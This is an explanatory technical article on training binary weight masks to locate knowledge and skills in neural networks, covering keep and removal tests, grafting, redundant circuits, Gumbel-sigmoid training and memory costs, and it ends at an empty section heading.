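# Learned weight masks for locating knowledge and skills in neural networks

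## What is a weight mask, and what can it show?

A weight mask assigns a zero or a one to each parameter of a trained neural network to mark a subset of them. Researchers use weight masks to find out which parts of a network are responsible for a particular ability, such as adding two numbers or completing "A house is a" with "building". They train the mask with gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error also used to train the network. This changes which parameters the mask selects but not the values of those parameters.

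A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they make up nearly all of its parameters. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes on the sum, usually after a simple step such as replacing a negative sum with zero. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads as well as neurons. An attention head consists of four weight matrices and moves information from one position in a text to another.

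Neurons and attention heads are components, and an edge between two components means that the output of one is an input to the other. Components and edges form a graph, and a circuit is a part of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit through 26 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 117 million parameters, so a mask over weights is far finer than a mask over heads. It is also finer than a mask over neurons. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) chose to mask weights because two functions can share a neuron but use different weights.

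To freeze a network is to hold its parameters at their trained values. Write f(x, θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ on an input x, and m for a mask of the same length as θ. The masked network is then

f(x, m ⊙ θ),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A one leaves a weight as it was and a zero switches it off. Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, give the example of the weights (0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1), which the mask (0, 1, 1, 0) turns into (0, 0.9, −0.5, 0). The set of weights that a mask selects is a subnetwork. The entries have to be exactly zero or one, since a mask with values in between could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes.

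A mask usually leaves out some parameters, which stay switched on. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) masked only the large weight matrices in the upper half of GPT-2's layers. They did not mask the embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers) or a few smaller groups of parameters.

### Keeping, removing and grafting

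The keep test runs f(x, m ⊙ θ), which keeps the selected weights and sets all other maskable weights to zero. If the remaining subnetwork still performs the function, it is sufficient for that function, but the full network may not have relied on those weights. For example, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, started with an untrained network whose random weights contained no mechanism for reading digits. They found masks that made it classify handwritten digits with 86% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.

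The removal test runs f(x, (1 − m) ⊙ θ), which sets the selected weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A subnetwork passes if the function disappears, which shows that the network, as it stands, needs at least some of those weights to perform the function. The weights may still not be specific to the function, because removing weights that all language depends on would also wipe out any single fact. Bayazit and colleagues therefore require the remaining model to keep its other knowledge and its general language ability.

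Zero is also an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues found that setting attention heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average output of earlier ones, so they substituted that average instead. Removing weights may disturb a network in the same way, regardless of what the weights were doing. The usual safeguard is to compare the learned mask with a random control mask, which selects the same number of weights at random. If removing those weights does as much harm, the learned mask has not located anything.

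Grafting applies where there are two versions of one network. A pretrained model has learned from a large general body of text; fine-tuning then trains it further on a particular task and changes its weights, and the difference between the fine-tuned and the pretrained weights is the weight update. Grafting gives the selected weights their fine-tuned values and all others their pretrained values:

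θ_graft = m ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − m) ⊙ θ_pretrained.

Suppose fine-tuning changes three weights from (0.2, 0.5, −0.1) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.6), and the mask selects only the last. Grafting gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.6), whereas a keep test on the fine-tuned model gives (0, 0, 0.6). Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) introduced this use of grafting in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They found that tiny grafts restored most of a fine-tuned skill, while keeping as many as 90% of the weights and zeroing the rest restored none of it without further training. A successful graft proves that the selected part of the weight update is sufficient, given everything the pretrained model already contains, but not that the rest of the update had no effect. Testing that would require undoing the selected changes, keeping all the others, and seeing whether the skill disappears.

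### A network with two redundant paths

If a network computes the same thing in two separate ways, the weights used in one of them can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, a network might have one input x, which is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B, and one output. Weight a₁ connects the input to A, and a₂ connects A to the output; b₁ and b₂ do the same for B. All four weights equal 1, and each neuron passes on the value it receives. The output is 1 if the sum it receives is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

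This network repeats its input. With x = 1, each path delivers 1 to the output, the sum is 2, and the output is 1. With x = 0, every value is 0.

If we keep only path A, using the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) over (a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂), the sum for x = 1 is 1. This is still above 0.5, so the output is still right and path A passes the keep test. Path B passes for the same reason. Removing either path leaves the other, which is enough to produce the right output, so both paths fail the removal test.

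| Selected weights | Keep test | Removal test |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ (path A) | passes | fails |
| b₁, b₂ (path B) | passes | fails |
| a₁, b₁ (one weight from each path) | fails | passes |
| a₁, a₂, b₁ | passes | passes |
| all four | passes | passes |

The pair a₁ and b₁ does the reverse. Without them no signal reaches either neuron, so the function is lost, but on their own they carry the signal no further than the neurons. Even a subnetwork that passes both tests can be incomplete. For example, a₁, a₂ and b₁ together pass both, but they leave out b₂, which has exactly the same role in the computation as a₂.

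The result depends on how the paths combine. If the output needed a sum of at least 1.5, both paths would have to be intact, so path A would fail the keep test and pass the removal test. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an AND gate and the original one, where either path is enough, an OR gate. They derive that a search for the smallest sufficient circuit needs only one branch of each OR gate, while a search for the smallest necessary circuit needs only one branch of each AND gate. In the toy network, a mask trained to pass the keep test with as few weights as possible will therefore keep only one path, and nothing in the training favours A over B. Two runs can return subnetworks that share no weights and both pass the keep test.

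Wang and colleagues discuss the same case of two parallel circuits and propose a stricter criterion, completeness, under which a circuit and the full network should still behave alike when the same parts are knocked out of both. A circuit consisting only of path A does poorly on this criterion, because knocking out path A leaves nothing in the circuit, while path B still works in the full network. Testing every possible knockout quickly becomes impractical, since the number of knockouts grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. Their own 26-head circuit seemed complete when they sampled knockouts at random, but a directed search then found knockouts on which the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the model's original score.

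Trained models do have this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues studied how a model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they disabled all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the model's score dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspected that this backup arose from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so favors networks with spare parts.

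Newer work shows that a backup circuit is not always present. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, after the first circuit was removed, a search for a second recovered almost nothing in all four models tested. This rules out only a compact backup that the same search method could have detected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0.0% for 69 of 75 circuits and to 0.44% for the other six. Both studies selected edges rather than weights, but the logic of the tests is the same.

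### The measures

The selected share is the fraction of the maskable weights that the subnetwork contains. Path A has a selected share of 2/4, or 50%.

Papers often report this quantity as "sparsity", but they define the term differently. Bayazit and colleagues report subnetworks with 98.6% sparsity, meaning that the mask leaves out 98.6% of the weights and selects 1.4%. Panigrahi and colleagues report a sparsity of 0.01%, meaning that the mask selects 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500. Both papers therefore describe small subnetworks, despite the very different percentages. The denominators also differ, because each paper counts only the weights that its mask could have selected.

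Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two subnetworks overlap. It is the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one. Csordás and colleagues also use intersection over minimum, which divides by the size of the smaller subnetwork instead. The subnetworks {a₁, a₂} and {a₁, a₂, b₁} share two weights and have three distinct weights between them, so their IoU is 2/3. Their intersection over minimum is 2/2 = 1, which shows that the smaller subnetwork is entirely inside the larger one. For paths A and B, both measures are 0.

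An IoU is hard to interpret without the value expected by chance. Two random masks that each select half of a large network's weights have an IoU of about 0.33, while two that each select 1.4% have an IoU of about 0.007. An IoU of 0.05 would therefore be far below chance for the larger masks but about seven times the chance value for the smaller ones.

For language models, the tests can use perplexity to measure how well the model still predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If removing a subnetwork lowers that probability to 1/100, perplexity rises to 100.

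Perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct token, whereas KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions, P and Q. It is the sum of P · ln(P/Q) over all outcomes, and it is zero if the distributions are equal. The order matters: the divergence is 0.51 from a fair coin (0.5, 0.5) to a biased one (0.9, 0.1), but 0.37 if P and Q are swapped. In mask studies, a KL divergence near zero between the original model and the masked one, on text unrelated to the target, indicates that the mask has left other behaviour unchanged.

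### From pruning to localization

Weight masks grew out of pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller. Around 1990 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated how much the error of a digit-reading network would rise if each parameter were set to zero, and deleted the parameters that mattered least. After retraining, the network performed almost as well without 60% of its roughly 2,600 parameters, while deleting parameters at random gave far worse results. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) reports that accuracy drops markedly without retraining. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) reset the surviving weights to their values from before training and trained only those weights again. Subnetworks of 10–20% of the original size or less matched the full network, but did far worse when they started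 from new random values. Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork whose initial weights already allow it to learn well. Mallya and colleagues froze the weights of a trained image classifier. For each new task, they learned a mask over those weights, which takes one bit of storage per weight, and trained a new final layer to assign the classes. On 250 classes of hand-drawn sketches, the masked network had an error rate of 22.7%, compared with 23.5% for a separately fine-tuned network. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, obtained comparable results with the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

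Those masks were meant to give a network a new ability, but researchers use much the same technique in localization to look for an ability the network already has. Csordás and colleagues used the keep and removal tests to look for functions such as addition and multiplication inside one small network. Bayazit and colleagues used removal to look for the weights behind particular facts, such as that a café is a restaurant. Panigrahi and colleagues used grafting to locate skills that come from fine-tuning, such as telling a favourable film review from a hostile one.

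## How is a yes-or-no mask over millions of weights trained?

Gradient descent adjusts each number according to how the loss would change if that number changed slightly. A mask entry cannot change slightly, because it is either zero or one. Trying every mask is infeasible because 20 weights already allow over a million masks, and each further weight doubles the count. Switching off one weight at a time is feasible for a small network, but it misses redundancy. In the network with two redundant paths, removing any single weight leaves the output correct, so this method would classify all four weights as dispensable.

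Researchers usually train a real number for each weight, its mask logit l, and derive the zero or one from it. The simplest rule would keep the weight if l is above zero and drop it otherwise. Raising l from 2.20 to 2.21 then leaves the mask and the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. This is true everywhere except at l = 0, where the mask jumps and has no derivative. To get a usable gradient, Csordás and colleagues use the logit to set the probability of keeping the weight, draw random masks from that probability, and use the gradient of a smooth function that closely follows the jump.

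### Drawing a mask from the logits

The sigmoid function σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)) turns any real number into a value between 0 and 1, which here is the probability of keeping the weight. Csordás and colleagues start every weight at a keep probability of 0.9. This corresponds to l = log(0.9/0.1) = log 9 ≈ 2.20, using natural logarithms. At each training step they draw two random numbers U₁ and U₂ for each weight, uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute

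s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ).

The temperature τ controls how sharply s moves towards 0 or 1. The noise subtracted from l is the difference between two draws from the Gumbel distribution, hence the name Gumbel-sigmoid. If s is above 0.5, the weight stays on for this step; otherwise it is switched off.

For example, if τ = 1 and a weight is at its starting logit of 2.20, drawing U₁ = 0.5 and U₂ = 0.9 gives noise of log(0.693/0.105) ≈ 1.88. Subtracting this from the logit leaves about 0.31 inside the sigmoid, so s ≈ 0.58 and the mask keeps the weight. With U₁ = 0.3 and the same U₂, the noise is about 2.44, so s ≈ 0.44 and the weight is masked out.

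Over many draws, this weight stays in exactly 90% of them. The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 when its argument is positive, so the weight stays if

e^l > log U₁ / log U₂.

Multiplying both sides by log U₂, which is negative, reverses the inequality, and exponentiating then gives U₂^(e^l) < U₁. For a fixed U₂, a uniform U₁ exceeds U₂^(e^l) with probability 1 − U₂^(e^l). The average of U₂^(e^l) over all values of U₂ is 1/(e^l + 1), so the probability of keeping the weight is

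1 − 1/(e^l + 1) = σ(l).

At the starting logit, e^l = 9, so the mask keeps the weight if U₁ > U₂⁹. When U₂ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.387, so the mask keeps the weight if U₁ = 0.5 and drops it if U₁ = 0.3.

### The straight-through estimator

Rounding s to zero or one brings back the jump, and with it the missing gradient. The straight-through estimator uses the rounded value when computing the network's output but the gradient of the unrounded value when updating the logit. Csordás and colleagues write the binary sample as

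b = [1(s > 0.5) − s]_stop + s,

where 1(s > 0.5) is one if s exceeds 0.5 and zero otherwise, and "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. For s = 0.58 the bracket is 0.42, so b = 0.42 + 0.58 = 1. For s = 0.44 the bracket is −0.44, so b = 0. The network therefore always runs with a truly binary mask, while the gradient passes through the last term as if b were s.

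The gradient of the loss L for one logit is then

∂L/∂l = (∂L/∂w′) · w · s(1 − s)/τ,

where w is the frozen weight and w′ = b · w is the value the network actually uses. Suppose w = 0.8 and the loss would fall if w′ were larger, with ∂L/∂w′ = −0.5. For s = 0.58 the gradient is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.24 ≈ −0.10, so a descent step raises l and makes the weight more likely to stay. With w = −0.8 the sign flips and l falls. The gradient is nearly the same for s = 0.44, when the weight is off, so a weight that happened to drop out can still come back.

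This gradient is approximate because it estimates the effect of a full jump from the slope at one point. Csordás and colleagues point out that the errors do not build up from layer to layer, because the mask acts directly on the weights and every gradient path passes through at most one such estimate. They set τ = 1 throughout, arguing that the temperature does not affect b and only rescales the gradient by 1/τ, which their optimizer, Adam, largely cancels. But the rescaling is not quite uniform, because s also depends on τ. At a low temperature, most draws give s(1 − s) close to zero and a few give a large gradient, which makes training noisier.

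Random masks add their own noise because each weight is either on or off in a single draw. Csordás and colleagues therefore drew several masks per batch (the set of examples processed in one training step) and applied each to a different part of the batch. They used four masks by default and eight in a harder experiment that trained the weights and masks together.

### Making the mask small

Nothing so far would remove a weight that is merely useless, because keeping it costs nothing. Csordás and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss:

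r = α · Σ l,

where the sum runs over all mask logits and α sets the strength. The gradient of this penalty is α for every logit, whatever its value. A weight that the task does not need thus drifts steadily downwards. With Adam and their usual learning rate for masks, 0.01, a logit with no other gradient acting on it falls by about 0.01 per step and goes from 2.20 to zero in roughly 220 steps, out of 20,000 in their arithmetic experiments. The logit of a weight that the task does need settles where the task gradient balances α. Had the penalty applied to σ(l) instead, its pull would have faded as the probability approached 0 or 1.

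After training, a fixed threshold replaces random sampling, and the mask keeps a weight if σ(l) > 0.5, which is the same as l > 0. Csordás and colleagues found that most probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold matters little. The threshold can matter a great deal if many weights are interchangeable. Suppose the network needs only one of ten weights, no matter which, and each has a keep probability of 0.4. A random mask keeps at least one of them 99.4% of the time, so the loss stays low during training, but the threshold removes all ten.

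Csordás and colleagues had this kind of problem with SCAN, a dataset of written commands that a network must translate into sequences of actions. Their LSTM, a network that reads its input one step at a time, had large word embeddings that provided many redundant routes into the next layer. The threshold removed all of that layer's input weights, so the researchers had to shrink the embeddings to 16 numbers per word.

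The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
hold the network's weights w fixed
set l[i] = 2.20 for every maskable weight i

repeat for the chosen number of steps:
    take a batch of examples of the target function
    split the batch into K parts            # K = 4 to 8
    total = 0
    for each part (x, y):
        for every weight i:
            draw U1, U2 uniformly from (0, 1)
            s    = sigmoid((l[i] - log(log U1 / log U2)) / tau)
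            hard = 1 if s > 0.5 else 0
            b[i] = stop_gradient(hard - s) + s
        total = total + loss(f(x, b * w), y) / K
    total = total + alpha * sum(l)
    change l, and only l, by one Adam step on total

for every weight i: m[i] = 1 if l[i] > 0 else 0
```

The loss here corresponds to the keep test. To isolate a fact, researchers use the removal test instead, with a loss that falls as the network loses the fact. They use grafting to locate a fine-tuned skill.

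### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The size of the subnetwork depends on α, so a poor choice can produce a false finding. If α is too low, the mask keeps weights that the function does not need, which makes two functions appear to share more weights than they do, and if α is too high, the mask discards weights that the function needs. Csordás and colleagues calibrate α by training a mask on everything the network can do, which should leave performance nearly intact. They raise α until performance starts to drop, then lower it slightly until the masked network performs well enough, for example above 95% of its original performance.

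In their tests, the same strength worked for networks of different sizes, and small changes to it made little difference, but it did not carry over between architectures. On SCAN, they used a strength (reported as α times the batch size) of 0.00003 for the LSTMs and 0.001 for the transformers, over thirty times as much. The share of weights a mask selects therefore depends partly on how much lost performance the researcher tolerates, and shares from papers with different tolerances are not directly comparable.

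At a fixed α, the random draws seem to have little effect on which weights the mask keeps. Csordás and colleagues trained ten small image classifiers and picked ten pairs of image classes for each. They trained two masks independently for every pair, and the average IoU between the two was 93%. Dropout would encourage redundancy and so lower the overlap, but these classifiers didn't use it.

### Why not let the mask take values in between?

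A continuous mask would have an ordinary gradient and need neither sampling nor a straight-through estimator. The problem is that it can also rescale weights. For example, suppose a neuron computes OR by adding two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of 1, and outputting 1 if the sum is at least 0.5. A mask of (0.3, 0.3) reduces both weights to 0.3. One active input then gives a sum of 0.3, which is below the threshold, and two give 0.6, which is above it, so the neuron computes AND. The four binary masks can only leave the OR unchanged, make the neuron copy one of its inputs, or make it always output 0.

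Masks with values between 0 and 1 are useful for adapting a model to a new task. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained masks of the form σ(S/T) over models that process both images and text, where S is a trained score for each weight and T is a fixed temperature. Each weight ends up between zero and its pretrained value. These masks outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on most of the paper's benchmarks, but this does not locate a function in the original network, because the mask has in effect retrained the network within narrow limits. A binary mask allows far fewer changes, but it still allows some, as Zhou and colleagues showed with masks on untrained networks.

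### Other ways to parameterize the mask

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2018) proposed hard-concrete gates, which reach exact zeros and ones without a straight-through estimator. Each gate takes a random sigmoid sample much like s, stretches it to a range from about −0.1 to 1.1, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. A sample of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and is clipped to 1, while a sample of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and is clipped to 0. A sample of 0.58 becomes about 0.60 and needs no clipping. The penalty is the expected number of non-zero gates, the "L0 norm", so it targets the size of the subnetwork more directly than a sum of logits does. However, some gates take fractional values during training and can then rescale weights as a continuous mask does.

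Top-k scoring keeps a share of the weights that is fixed in advance. Each weight has a score, and the network runs with only the highest-scoring weights. If four weights have scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 and the share is 50%, the mask keeps the weights with 0.9 and 0.5. If training then raises the score of 0.4 to 0.6, that weight replaces the one with 0.5. The gradient again passes straight through the selection, and α is unnecessary. Ramanujan and colleagues devised this algorithm for untrained networks, and Béna and Goodman (2021) used it on trained ones in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. Their network had two halves that each received an image of one digit, and they trained a mask for recognizing each digit.

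The share of weights must now be chosen instead of α, which is also difficult, and fixing it makes it impossible to tell whether one function needs more weights than another. Béna and Goodman chose 5%, the highest share at which the mask for a digit lay entirely within the half of the network that received that digit when only one connection ran in each direction between the halves. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a similar score for each weight and removes weights from fine-tuned language models to improve them.

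A plain sigmoid without noise is simpler still. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used σ(l/τ) to find the weights that sustain edited facts in language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They lowered the temperature τ from 6 during training so that the mask values moved towards 0 and 1. They penalised the mask only if it removed more than 10% of the layer's weights, instead of applying a constant penalty.

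Their logits start around 0.85, which gives mask values of only about 0.54, so training begins with every weight in the layer at roughly half its strength. After training, the mask values have to be rounded to 0 or 1, and the best threshold was 0.7 for one model, 0.85 for another and 0.9 for the third. Because of this rounding, the network they test differs slightly from the one they trained, unlike in straight-through training, and the threshold is another setting to tune.

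*LEAP* (Mozaffari, Hourri and colleagues, 2026) combines noise with gradual sharpening to prune language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its mask value is σ((c · l + g)/τ), where l is the logit and g is random noise. Over 2,000 steps, the scale c rises from 25 to 350 and τ falls from 4 to 0.05, which makes the sigmoid about a thousand times steeper. The noise is a single Gumbel draw rather than the difference of two, so a logit of zero gives a mask value above one half in 63% of draws instead of 50%.

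Mozaffari and colleagues rejected the straight-through method because they considered it unstable in large language models, but they report no experiment on this. Zhang and colleagues trained binary masks with a straight-through estimator on language models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and matched or beat full fine-tuning on most benchmarks. But their masks used top-k scores without random draws and removed at most a few percent of the weights, while Mozaffari and colleagues removed half or more. Random draws that start at a keep probability of 0.9 switch off a tenth of all weights from the first step, which may harm a large model more than the small networks Csordás and colleagues used.

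Training can also start from a mask produced by a rule that takes little compute. Panigrahi and colleagues begin with the weights that fine-tuning changed most and take only a few gradient steps from there, which keeps the mask small. Mozaffari and colleagues begin with Wanda, a pruning rule that ranks each weight by its size times the typical strength of its input. They set the initial logit to +3 for the weights that Wanda keeps and −3 for all others.

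On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, starting from random logits instead gave the same average accuracy on six benchmarks (44.9%) but raised perplexity from 11.9 to 14.4. The non-random start is clearly useful for pruning. Its drawback for localization is that two runs that stay close to the same starting mask will produce heavily overlapping masks whether or not the function has a unique location.

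### What it costs in memory

Every maskable weight needs a logit, and the optimizer needs further numbers for each logit. As *NeuroAda* (2025) notes, AdamW, the standard variant of Adam, stores two running averages for each trained parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, usually at 32 bits (4 bytes) each. For a model with 7 billion parameters, all of them maskable, this comes to:

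| Stored during training | Bytes per weight | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| frozen weights, at 16 bits | 2 | 14 GB |
| mask logits, at 32 bits | 4 | 28 GB |
| the optimizer's two averages | 8 | 56 GB |
| gradients of the logits, at 32 bits | 4 | 28 GB |
| total | 18 | 126 GB |

The logits and the optimizer's averages alone take 84 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on each A100 processor that Holmov and colleagues used. Training must also store the intermediate results needed to compute gradients, which took up most of the memory in Mozaffari and colleagues' experiments with texts of 4,096 tokens. The finished mask takes only 0.9 GB at one bit per weight, or 7 GB in the software library PyTorch, which uses one byte for each entry.

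Training a mask over a whole model therefore takes about as many computing resources as fine-tuning it, even though no weight changes. Zhang and colleagues measured peak memory use on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters attached to an image encoder. Full fine-tuning needed 61.2 GB, and masking both the attention and the other large matrices needed 55.1 GB. Mozaffari and colleagues needed 276 GPU-hours to train a mask for a model with 8 billion parameters. Their mask had to preserve general ability and trained on about 2 billion tokens. A narrow function would require far fewer, but localization needs a new mask for each function.

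### Recent ways to reduce it

Masking fewer weights is the most direct way to reduce memory and compute. When Zhang and colleagues masked only the attention matrices, peak memory fell to 38.1 GB. Holmov and colleagues masked a single layer and needed about 15 to 40 GPU-hours per mask. They knew which layer to mask because the editing methods they studied had changed it. In general, a mask over part of a network cannot show whether the function also depends on weights elsewhere.

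The optimizer's memory use can also be reduced. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, describes variants that compress their running averages, share them among groups of parameters or store them at lower precision. At 8 bits per value, the two averages in the table would take 14 GB instead of 56 GB.

*Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reduces the memory needed to train networks whose weights are themselves binary. Standard training for these networks resembles mask training in that it stores a 32-bit number behind each binary value. With Adam's two averages and the binary value itself, this takes 97 bits per weight. The paper's method instead uses a small buffer that carries rounding errors from one step to the next, and needs 3 to 9 bits per weight. For 7 billion weights, that would reduce 85 GB to between 3 and 8 GB. Whether the method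 would work for masks over a frozen network is an open question, because a mask's trained bits switch existing weights on and off instead of being the weights.

*MaskPro* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses policy gradient, which draws a mask, runs the model, and makes that mask more likely if the loss was low and less likely if it was high. For a single independent logit, the update is proportional to the loss times (b − σ(l)). The method needs only the model's output, so it doesn't have to compute gradients through the network or store intermediate results. Unlike the straight-through estimator, it gives the true gradient on average.

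The drawback is noise, because some batches of text are harder than others, and in a large model this variation outweighs the difference between a good mask and a bad one. Sun and colleagues found that the plain version learned almost nothing. It worked once they subtracted the loss of a fixed starting mask on the same batch, and then a running average of the remaining difference.

They tested the method on pruning that keeps two of every four consecutive weights. For LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, it used 36 GB of memory, while MaskLLM, an earlier method that computes gradients through the network, used 331 GB. But its mask gave a worse perplexity, 17.2 compared with 12.6 for MaskLLM and 8.7 for the unpruned model. For localization, a gap of this size could matter more than the memory saved, because a search that does not find the best mask may keep weights that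 the function does not need or leave out some that it does.

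## Do trained networks reuse the same weights for the same operation?

A programmer who needs multiplication in two places writes one function and calls it twice. A network that worked this way would need to learn multiplication only once, and examples from both places would train the same weights. It could also handle a wider range of inputs. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a network that computes a · b and (c + d) · e. If a, b, c and d all lie between 0 and 9, c + d can be as large as 18, so a multiplier shared by both expressions would learn to handle numbers that never occur in a · b.

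The researchers developed their weight masks to look for two properties, specialization and reuse. Specialization is using different weights for very different functions, and reuse is using the same weights every time the network performs the same function. A network that used all its weights for everything would have reuse without specialization. If it instead had a separate copy of addition for every place that needs it, it would have specialization without reuse. Both properties are matters of degree, and nobody knows how much sharing to expect in a given network, so the researchers relied mainly on how accuracy changed under different masks and less on counts of shared weights.

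Weight sharing also depends on where the inputs and outputs are. Two functions that use the same input and output neurons tend to share weights from the start, whatever they compute, and functions with separate neurons tend not to. Csordás and colleagues tested for specialization with shared inputs and outputs and for reuse with separate ones, so in both tests the arrangement favored the opposite of the property they were looking for.

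### Different functions

To test for specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a feedforward network to add or multiply two two-digit numbers, depending on a signal in the input, and give the result modulo 100 (its last two digits). The feedforward network, which passes its input through a series of layers once, had five layers of 2,000 neurons. When accuracy was nearly perfect, they froze the weights and trained one mask on additions and another on multiplications.

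In the keep test, each subnetwork performed its own operation with 100% accuracy and the other with at most 3%. The feedforward subnetworks tended to ignore the signal and perform their own operation. For example, the addition subnetwork would answer 46 instead of 8 when told to multiply 12 by 34. The LSTM subnetworks mostly gave a number that was neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that the LSTM's two operations were more intertwined.

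The two subnetworks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers between them. The multiplication subnetwork had 3.8 times as many weights as the addition subnetwork. This alone limits their IoU to 1/3.8, or 0.26, even if the smaller one lay entirely inside the larger, so a low IoU is weak evidence of specialization here. The removal test is more informative. These are the average accuracies after removing each subnetwork, where guessing would give 1%:

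| Network | Removed subnetwork | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| feedforward | addition | 13% | 69% |
| feedforward | multiplication | 20% | 17% |
| LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | multiplication | 1% | 2% |

Only removing the addition subnetwork from the feedforward network left much of the other operation working. The two operations use partly different weights, but in both networks, removing either operation damaged the other. The amount of sharing also changed with network size, even among networks with far more neurons than the task required, so the task alone does not determine it.

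The results were clearer for image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and ships. Features such as edges and colours are useful for all ten, so the classes could plausibly share most of their weights. Csordás and colleagues trained a control mask on all ten classes and then ten more masks, each on data without one class. They always used the control mask in the output layer, so the missing class stayed connected to its output neuron. Any drop in performance on that class would then come from the earlier layers, which detect features.

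In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, it fell by almost 100%. Accuracy on the other classes fell little in both networks. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to classify airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Dropout made the small network depend more on such class-specific weights, and the drops were roughly 30 to 40% smaller in a version trained without it.

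These drops may overstate how many weights serve only one class. While the mask is training, the network still has an output neuron for the missing class, but that class is never the right answer, so any mask that makes it less likely lowers the loss. The mask may therefore remove some weights because they support "airplane", not just because they aren't needed for the other nine classes.

### The same function in two places

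In the test for reuse, a network had to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, with separate input and output neurons for each pair. A feedforward network can't use one adder for both sums at once, so Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair at a time and set the other pair to zero. An LSTM can do one sum after the other. One LSTM received both pairs together for six steps, and another received each pair alone for three steps.

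If a network reused its adder, removing the weights for a + b would also destroy c + d. In fact, the other sum survived almost intact:

| Network | Removed subnetwork | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| feedforward | a + b | 20% | 94% |
| feedforward | c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | c + d | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | a + b | 4% | 96% |
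| LSTM, one pair at a time | c + d | 99% | 3% |

The low values in the table are weaker evidence than the high ones because each pair has its own input neurons, and removing the weights attached to them would disable that sum whatever happened in the hidden layers. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which they removed a subnetwork's weights only from the hidden layers. In the input and output layers, they kept only the weights selected by a mask for the full task. With both pairs presented together, the LSTM's accuracy was 16% on the sum whose weights they had removed and at least 97% on the other. In the feedforward network, accuracy fell to 7 or 8% on the sum whose weights they had removed, but it also fell to 62 or 63% on the other. The hidden layers were the same as in the first version, so the 94% and 92% in the table must have depended partly on spare connections in the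 input and output layers.

In a third version, Csordás and colleagues again removed a subnetwork's hidden weights but left the input and output layers whole. Accuracy was around 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights were gone. The hidden layers apparently contain spare circuits for addition, much like the network with two redundant paths. The researchers say the cause is unclear.

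Redundancy complicates the finding about reuse. Suppose the hidden layers contain several adders and each pair of inputs connects to more than one of them. The masks for a + b and c + d could then keep different adders, even if the full network used all of them for both sums.

A control experiment by Csordás and colleagues removes part of this doubt. After training a feedforward network on the two sums, they copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other. This made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers, and masks trained separately for the two sums shared almost all of their hidden weights. The method can therefore detect sharing, and it doesn't pick among spare adders at random. But in the original network, each pair had different input weights, which may have made a different adder easiest to keep for each pair.

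The researchers also checked whether the masks had changed the operation a network performed, by masking only about half of its layers. If the masked half had started to compute something new, the other half could no longer have used its output. Accuracy dropped little in almost every case. The exception was masking the early layers of their largest feedforward network for double addition, which had four layers of 2,000 neurons each. A version with 800 neurons per layer did not have this problem. The researchers suspect that the larger network adds up the results of several parallel routes, and that the mask cut these routes off halfway. This would fit with the spare adders.

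### Sharing when space runs out

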